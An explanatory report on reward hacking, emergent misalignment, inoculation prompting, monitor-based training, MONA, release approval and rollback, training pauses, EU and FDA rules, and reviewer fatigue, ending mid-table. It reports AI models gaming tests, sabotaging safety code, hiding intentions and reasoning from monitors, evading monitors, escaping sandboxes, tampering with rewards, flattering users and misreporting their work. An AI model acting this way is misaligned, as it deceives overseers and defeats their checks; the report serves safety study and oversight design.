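Testing has to cover more than the original trick, because training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to other kinds that nobody trained. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports a prominent case. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They described these tricks either in synthetic documents added to its training data or in its prompt. They then trained the model in real Anthropic coding environments where the tricks worked, and it learned to use them.

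As the model learned to game its reward, it also did worse on tests of other behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had told the model about the tricks and chosen environments that were vulnerable to them, so these rates do not predict how often products in ordinary use would misbehave.

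Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved tools. Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable.

Attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found it in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. Their evaluations included scenarios where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to game misbehaved more than models trained on a repaired version of the same problems.

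*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the UK AI Security Institute consistently got four open models to game their reward, but that the models' wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the post's own experiments, the researchers found no misaligned persona, though successful gaming was also rare. Wider misbehaviour is therefore a risk worth testing for, but not an inevitable result of gaming.

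Those tests need to resemble the training that went wrong. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format. They also tried training the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. Misaligned answers were much rarer, but the coding format still produced them 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. The invented assistant's developers should therefore test it both in ordinary conversation and in coding sessions where the code's tests fail and the assistant can change them.

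### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy in Anthropic's study, *inoculation prompting*, adds a line to the training prompt that permits the shortcut. The developers leave that line out when they release the model. In the study, inoculation reduced wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model gamed its tasks more than 99% of the time. Jose and Stastny also found that inoculated models learned to game their tasks but scored about as well on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to do so.

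One explanation is that a model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. When training rewards forbidden cheating, it may also strengthen that wider pattern of bad conduct. If the prompt permits the shortcut, the model can take it and still be an obedient assistant. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as tying the behaviour to an unusual prompt, so the behaviour has less influence once the prompt is removed.

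Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model this idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its answers then favoured gaming, even when challenged. But after it learned to game, its combined misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between gaming and misconduct. A model's stated view of a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how training on that behaviour will affect it.

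The main objection to inoculation is that the model still learns to game, and may do so faster. The benefit is also inconsistent, since the UK AI Security Institute's team found no measurable gain in the models it tested. Some prompts may be too weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many prompts failed to bring out the behaviour they were supposed to explain, and cites evidence that those that do bring it out inoculate better.

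The unwanted behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same prompt in testing, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 11.6% when the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model. In a different experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning brought back unwanted behaviour. These experiments used fixed training examples, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so 11.6% may be the better guide to what would happen there.

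*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default, but that the behaviour can still be elicited. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding a small set of clean examples reduced leakage into other contexts and preserved more of the desired behaviour, although the model would still misbehave on request. Inoculation is therefore most useful against exploits that nobody has found, and developers should fix the exploits they know about.

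### Whether to train against a monitor

Developers can also lower the reward whenever a monitor flags gaming. The system can then earn more by gaming less or by gaming in ways that the monitor misses. Either change reduces flags, so developers can't tell from a fall in flags which one has happened.

Suppose a pass scores 1, and a failed or flagged attempt scores 0. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the invented assistant's honest attempts at hard tasks score 0.29 on average. If gaming always gets past the grader but the monitor catches it 90% of the time, gaming scores only 0.1 on average. If the assistant's gaming changes so that the monitor catches only 60% of it, that average rises to 0.4. Gaming scores higher than honest work on hard tasks when the catch rate is below about 71%. On easy tasks, honest work averages 0.88, so the catch rate would have to fall below 12% for gaming to score higher.

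Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed this kind of adaptation in a small model. A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked, because the model found the monitor's blind spots during training. Interventions that gave the model a stronger signal suppressed more gaming but were more likely to teach it to evade the monitor. Including easier problems reduced gaming, as expected from the arithmetic above. Careful design also helped, and some improved monitors brought gaming down to its level before training.

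The choice is harder when the monitor reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide that reasoning while it continues to cheat. The company now withholds the reasoning from the automated graders that set rewards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for this practice on the grounds that reasoning that training does not directly reward may still contain information the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

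A grader that cannot see the reasoning may reward an attempt whose reasoning openly describes a plan to cheat. Hiding the reasoning from the grader also does not guarantee that the reasoning will be candid. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found that when the prompt forbade gaming, models often disguised it in their reasoning.

The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that monitoring still worked. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not seem to make models' behaviour much harder to predict from their reasoning.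 Direct pressure on the reasoning could have a different effect.

For the invented assistant, a reasonable compromise is to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the grader. The company could penalise an attempt when a rerun with the original tests confirms the gaming, since that evidence does not depend on how the assistant describes its work. The company should keep the assistant's reasoning and at least one monitor out of the reward, so it still has an independent way to find gaming.

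### Rewarding one step at a time

Some gaming takes several steps. The hypothetical assistant might loosen a project's test settings early in a job, which earns no reward at the time, and then, 20 steps later, submit faulty code that passes the tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier change to the settings.

*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, breaks this connection. An overseer considers where each step is likely to lead and gives it an approval score. Training then pushes the system to raise

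approval now + γ × approval at the next step + … , over *h* steps,

where γ is the discount on later approval and *h* is small. With *h* = 1, only approval of the current step counts. If the overseer scores loosening the settings at 0 and investigating the fault at 0.5, training favours the investigation, however many points the loosened settings would have earned later.

Training needs both a one-step horizon and a reward based on the overseer's approval. A system that looks only one step ahead can still learn a trick that earns the ordinary reward immediately, and a system that plans many steps ahead can game approval by influencing the overseer.

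*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined one of the original tests of MONA. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to put a ball in a box in view of a camera. It can game the task by blocking the camera, which removes a penalty and lets it score twice. The original version of MONA used exact approval, calculated with full knowledge of the game. Heath replaced this with learned approval, which uses two models. One estimates the chance that a step belongs to the intended behaviour, the other estimates the chance that it belongs to gaming, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second.

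| Training method | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent did not game its reward, but it rarely completed the task as intended. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to game, so the 0% gaming rate is weak evidence of safety. The comparison also exaggerates how much ability is lost with learned approval, because the first two rows come from data released with the original study, which trained for about a million steps, while Heath's agent trained for only 1,536. Most of the learned-approval results come from single runs. Longer training might restore the lost ability or bring back the gaming.

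Even a well-trained overseer would limit what the system could discover, which is why Silver and Sutton object to basing rewards on judgements people make before seeing the results. Basing approval more on actual results would relax that limit, but Heath notes that it would also make MONA more like ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA would suit the invented assistant best for steps that an engineer can judge before seeing the outcome, such as changes to test settings.

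## Approving, releasing and reversing updates

A model can pass every test and still behave badly with real users, so a company needs a way to release an update gradually and reverse it. The company should decide in advance who may do either, because there is no time to debate this for each update when a new version comes out every few hours.

### A release procedure

AWS advises against letting an agent change its own behaviour while it works, because one bad automatic change could reach every user. It recommends testing changes offline and then releasing them gradually. For the invented assistant, this could take six steps.

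1. An engineer classifies the change by what differs from the current release: the weights, harness, data sources, reward, graders, permissions or tests.
2. The class of change determines who has to approve it.
3. The company runs *blocking tests*, which the new version must pass before anyone may release it.
4. A random 5% of users get the new version, and the rest keep the old one.
5. Staff watch both groups for a period they set beforehand.
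6. The approver extends the release in stages or reverses it.

| Change | Who approves it | Extra evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or harness text, made with the approved reward, graders and data sources | The release engineer on duty, within limits that a senior person has already approved | None beyond the usual tests |
| Reward, feedback signals or graders | The person accountable for the reward, and a reviewer outside the training team | Old and new scores for the same attempts, and a search for side effects |
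| Permissions, such as a new tool or internet access | The head of security | Attempts to misuse the new access in an isolated copy |
| The limits, blocking tests or approval rules | A senior leader who does not manage the training team | A written reason, and a list of recent releases that the new rule would have decided differently |
| Return to an earlier version that passes the current tests | Any engineer on duty | None in advance, but a review afterwards |

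A program should make the comparison in the first step, so that nobody can accidentally release a new reward as a routine update. A new reward needs a fresh decision because the company chose its tests with the old reward's faults in mind, and those tests may miss the new reward's faults. New permissions also need a fresh decision, since an assistant that has never had internet access has no record of using it safely.

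As with the grader, the system should not be able to change its safety requirements. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends this for robots that improve themselves. The hypothetical assistant could suggest a change to the grader or the requirements but could not install it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

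Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

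Evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The company's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure of success, so this test, like Cursor's, partly measured what training had rewarded. The favourable result was therefore weak evidence.

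Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. The testers had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the good numbers over these impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

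The procedure above would have required a second person to approve the new thumbs reward, and that person might have asked what other behavior it would encourage. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the faulty version, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, since the A/B test had missed it. After reversing an update, a company also has to keep the faulty version's records out of the next one.

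OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and describe the known limitations of every update, however small.

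In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

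The cancellation fits the promise to block launches over behaviour. But the model's measured scores had fallen, so the cancellation does not show what OpenAI would do if the scores looked good and only the testers had doubts, as happened in 2025.

After incidents with a model built for long jobs, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures it had observed into evaluations. It reports that improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

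### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial on a small share of users can detect large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the success rate is *p*<sub>1</sub> with the old version and *p*<sub>2</sub> with the new one, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

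The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. These are the results for the invented assistant.

| Change to detect | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 72% to 67% | 1,300 |
| Success falls from 72% to 71% | 32,000 |
| Success falls from 72% to 71.5% | 127,000 |
| A harm becomes twice as common, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 tasks | 235,000 |

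If 5% of users have the new version, they supply about 5,000 tasks a day, so a trial that can detect a one-point fall takes more than six days. A company on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's could not wait that long. Even with all users included, the invented assistant handles only about 21,000 tasks in five hours, too few for one of the trial's two groups. Its developers would have to rely on offline tests for each update and run a proper trial on, say, one version a week.

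The trial needs more tasks if tasks from the same programmer resemble each other. With 20 tasks per programmer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need 2.9 times as many, or about 93,000 in each group.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about three times in a group of 32,000, with a 4% chance of not appearing at all, but after a full release it would happen ten times a day. Three cases are also too few to tell whether the new version is worse than the old one. For serious harms, such as deleting a customer's data, staff should stop the expansion after one confirmed case until someone has found the cause, rather than wait for a statistically significant difference. Before the trial, engineers can also test the assistant in many situations where the harm is likely, which reveals more than ordinary use would.

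If staff check the results ten times during a trial and stop at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. They should therefore judge small differences only at the end of the planned period, though a daily check is still useful for catching large ones. With 5,000 tasks a day, chance alone would rarely lower the success rate by two points, so a fall of that size deserves immediate attention.

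### Losses that add up across releases

Suppose the invented company allows each release to lose up to half a percentage point against its predecessor. Ten releases could lower the success rate from 72% to 67%, even though each met the limit. Random variation makes such a decline more likely, because a trial with 32,000 tasks in each group would miss a half-point loss about 71% of the time.

As with behaviour rates, the remedy is to also compare every release with a fixed reference version. If the limit on total loss against that version is one point, a third half-point loss breaks it. The accumulated loss is also much easier to detect than each small one. A trial needs 127,000 tasks in each group to find a half-point fall but only 1,300 to find a five-point fall. The company could keep the reference version running for 1% of users, which would give it 1,000 tasks a day for comparison. Changing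 the reference version should need the same approval as changing a limit, because otherwise the drift could start again from a lower level.

A fixed reference catches only losses that affect measured behaviour. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied overlapping safeguards, where removing one has no visible effect while another still works. In one of its settings, an assistant keeps notes that contain several people's login details. The assistant's harness had four written rules against using the wrong person's account, and with the main model tested, either of two of those rules was enough on its own. The researchers deleted one rule at a time and recorded whether an automatic test would accept the new harness.

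Five of six runs ended without adequate protection when the test accepted any version that solved more tasks in a batch of 40. Also requiring the gain to be statistically significant reduced that number to zero, because most of the apparent gains had been luck.

Significance testing did not help when a safeguard carried a real performance penalty. In a second setting, some rules slowed the agent or caused it to leave work unfinished, so deleting them raised its score. Larger batches made the problem worse because they made smaller gains detectable. At one penalty level, all six harnesses kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks but lost it with batches of 40.

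The loss of safety rules can stay hidden until something else changes. One harness that had lost three rules caused harm in 2.5% of runs with its usual model, but in 57.5% when So and colleagues switched to a weaker one. They found two remedies. The company can prevent the improvement process from editing safety rules, or switch off one safeguard at a time and check that the others still hold. The researchers chose the deletions themselves in 393 of their 411 runs, so the results show which deletions such tests let through, but not how often a self-improving system would propose them.

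An AI assistant might be told not to delete files and also have a program that blocks deletions. Before each release, engineers could turn off the program in an isolated copy of the system and test whether the assistant still follows the instruction. If it doesn't, the company has only one safeguard left, even though no files have been lost.

### Failures that survive updates

Finding a failure does not always remove it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models programs that must check permission before acting, and had the models repeatedly rewrite them to make them cheaper to run. Some rewritten programs saved the result of an earlier check and repeated the check only when a local version number changed. These programs passed every test until the researchers made permission depend on a second approval, which someone could withdraw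 without changing the local number. When that approval was withdrawn, they kept acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, still behaved correctly.

In 72 runs, the researchers varied which program the system retested after the rules changed: the one it was about to edit, the one it was about to put into use, or both.

| Programs tested under the new rules | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
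|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the program to be edited | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the program to be used | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

A separate experiment used parts of two existing self-improvement systems, which keep an archive of past programs and their scores. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program because of its high old score, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. Rescoring the archive under the new rules gave correct results in all 48 runs on the main tests, but new combinations of events still exposed three unsafe programs.

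Failures also persisted when the rules had not changed. A common policy is to keep the current version if every proposed replacement fails its tests, which is sensible only if the current version is safe. Zhang and colleagues started from failed programs and found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, but returning to the original made them safe.

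The starting point for repairs also mattered. When the same 42 failed programs were repaired over six rounds, 14 remained unsafe if the edits started from the faulty version, compared with one if they started from the original. The advantage varied with the editing model, and one model repaired all its programs from either starting point.

In a longer test, systems that fully checked every version, or reverted only to versions that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if the company uses a version only briefly.

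These were small programs with exact rules, a correct original and reliable tests, and few companies have all three. The invented assistant's developers could still adopt the main precautions. They should record which rules and tests each checkpoint passed, and rerun the current tests before restoring an old one. If no version passes, they can switch off the affected function, for example by stopping the assistant from running commands but letting it suggest edits.

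### Permission to continue training

A model can also cause harm before release if it has tools during training and escapes its isolated environment, or *sandbox*. Some companies have therefore begun to require approval for training as well as release.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in summer 2026, after Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security evaluations. During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor for escape attempts and adapted it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an improved monitor was ready.

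The company had already stepped in twice that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired one needed a new certificate before it could return to training. During review, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

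Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had gamed or could game, to see what such faults could do. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports treating a new training environment as a change that needs approval, although this is Anthropic's own account and it chose the environments for their faults.

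OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of good behaviour, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models. A second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration fault. That pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

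During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them a long-term aim for AI because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous there.

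卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the fullest account of the approval process. Under the proposal, a safety case covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A newly discovered fault that undermines the safety case should trigger a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

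The veto and the dissenting report address the weakness in the GPT-4o decision, where doubts carried no formal weight when the numbers were favourable. But everyone involved works for the company that wants the model. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central service called Control Room checks whether each job may continue and can cut off its output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the service fails, it blocks every request. Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than the 24 hours OpenAI needed to restore GPT-4o, but stopping a research job is simpler than replacing a model while millions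 of people are using it.

Outsiders will also see some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's models and training material. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests.

US government agencies published voluntary advice on such incidents in October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also advise developers to confirm that an agent's monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting it after an incident.

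### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has rules for systems that continue to learn after release. They apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety in certain products. An ordinary coding assistant is not high-risk, but a version sold to employers for evaluating programmers' performance would normally count as high-risk.

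Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. For instance, a hiring tool that learns only from the people its users hire would get little evidence that it had wrongly rejected applicants from one college.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each update.

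Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. A change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to include the measures that will keep the system compliant. A provider could therefore plan for monthly retraining within stated limits, but a vague plan to "improve the system" would not exempt later changes from a new assessment.

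These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

US medical-device law already lets regulators approve changes to a device in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

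The FDA recommends that such plans for AI have three parts. The first describes each planned change and states whether software or people will carry it out. The second sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. OpenAI's separate tests of the GPT-4o changes could not assess their combined effect.

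The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for fractures on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the program still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set. Looking for tumours would be a new use outside the plan, so the manufacturer would need to apply again.

Section 515C also limits drift. Manufacturers often get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they have to compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes.

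## Limits of human overseers, and which duties AI can take over

Release limits, vetoes and safety cases depend on someone noticing a problem, but an engineer who has approved hundreds of sound updates in a row has had little practice at spotting a bad one.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who operate automated industrial plants. Automation handles the routine work and leaves operators with the rare emergencies, which are the hardest cases. As automation does more, operators' skills fade and they have only a vague idea of what the plant has been doing, so they are less prepared to take over.

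A programmer who used to fix invoices by hand would know that the last day of the month causes trouble. After a year of approving the hypothetical assistant's repairs, she might not think to check that day.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It describes *approval fatigue*, in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

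*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI weakened their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills that reviewers need. It did not make them significantly faster on average. Because the experiments tested people learning something new, they don't show that experts who use AI forget what they already know.

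### Review under load

Even a skilled reviewer can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

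Ten months later, the number per engineer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Some of that rise reflected a company-wide trend. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and reported a 1.46-fold increase as their main estimate.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

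| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were about 3,100 at the end. Applying the percentages to those totals, we find that the number with written comments rose from 390 to about 650, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to about 990. Each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful work as before, while most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review.

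The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because a lot of obviously broken code would probably have caused more reversals. But these rates do not show that review was as good as before, since a steady merge rate could mean either that the code was just as good or that reviewers had become more lenient.

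Reversals also depend on someone noticing a fault. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty and staff find and reverse half of them, so the reversal rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but busier staff find and reverse only a quarter of them, the reversal rate is still 2%, while the share of merged changes that are faulty and still in the product triples from 2% to 6%. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers only one company, which gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools.

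Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain in open-source projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. If people wrote the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, so reviewers may be as diligent as before but have far more to read.

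Other studies suggest that some AI-written changes are reviewed closely while many get no explicit review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's, but that those from four of the five agents received more comments. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes also received about 9% more comments than similar changes by the same author.

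### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight can also damage the next version of a system. If a company counts approval as success, a tired reviewer's approval rewards whatever the agent did. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it even easier to approve work without thinking.

Suppose reviewers approve all 72,000 tasks that the hypothetical assistant completes each day, along with 20% of its 28,000 failures when they are alert and 50% when they are tired. Tiredness would then raise the approval rate from 77.6% to 86% with no change in the assistant. The share of approved work that is wrong would more than double, from 7.2% to 16.3%. If approval scores 1 and rejection 0, an honest report of failure would score 0, while a confident account of a failed repair would score an average of 0.2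 from alert reviewers and 0.5 from tired ones.

There is evidence for parts of this loop. People do approve work carelessly, and in the simulated booking conversations described earlier, training on flawed approval taught a model to make false claims of success. But Mitchell and colleagues call the complete loop "potential" and present no experiment that traces it from tired reviewers to a retrained model and back. A company could check for the loop by having rested reviewers re-examine a random sample of approvals after each update. If they found more wrong approvals with each new version, even though the original reviewers' workload had stayed the same, the loop might be real.

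### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, including deliberate friction, rotation and regular practice without AI. The evidence for these remedies is uneven and comes mostly from other kinds of work.

Friction means making reviewers think before they approve, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to think first followed wrong AI advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the designs that helped most the worst ratings. The experiment involved short decisions about food, and over hours of code review, constant interruptions could add to approval fatigue. Writing a two-minute judgement on each of 200 flagged tasks would take almost seven hours, but limiting this to the 20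 tasks that involve customer data would reduce the time to 40 minutes.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied attention by asking people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. This supports rotating people who look for rare cases of gaming, with short shifts. But a code reviewer also has to understand the project, and frequent rotation makes that harder.

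The closest evidence on practice comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that the invented assistant's reviewers would get better practice from diagnosing a fault without AI than from typing out code. The study does not show how much practice would preserve these skills.

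Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Employers can monitor review times and how often reviewers disagree with an agent, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is surveillance and that the measures could become targets.

### What AI already does

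AI systems already do some of the work in every duty, though they rarely take over the decision at the centre of it.

| Duty | What AI already does | What people still need to do |
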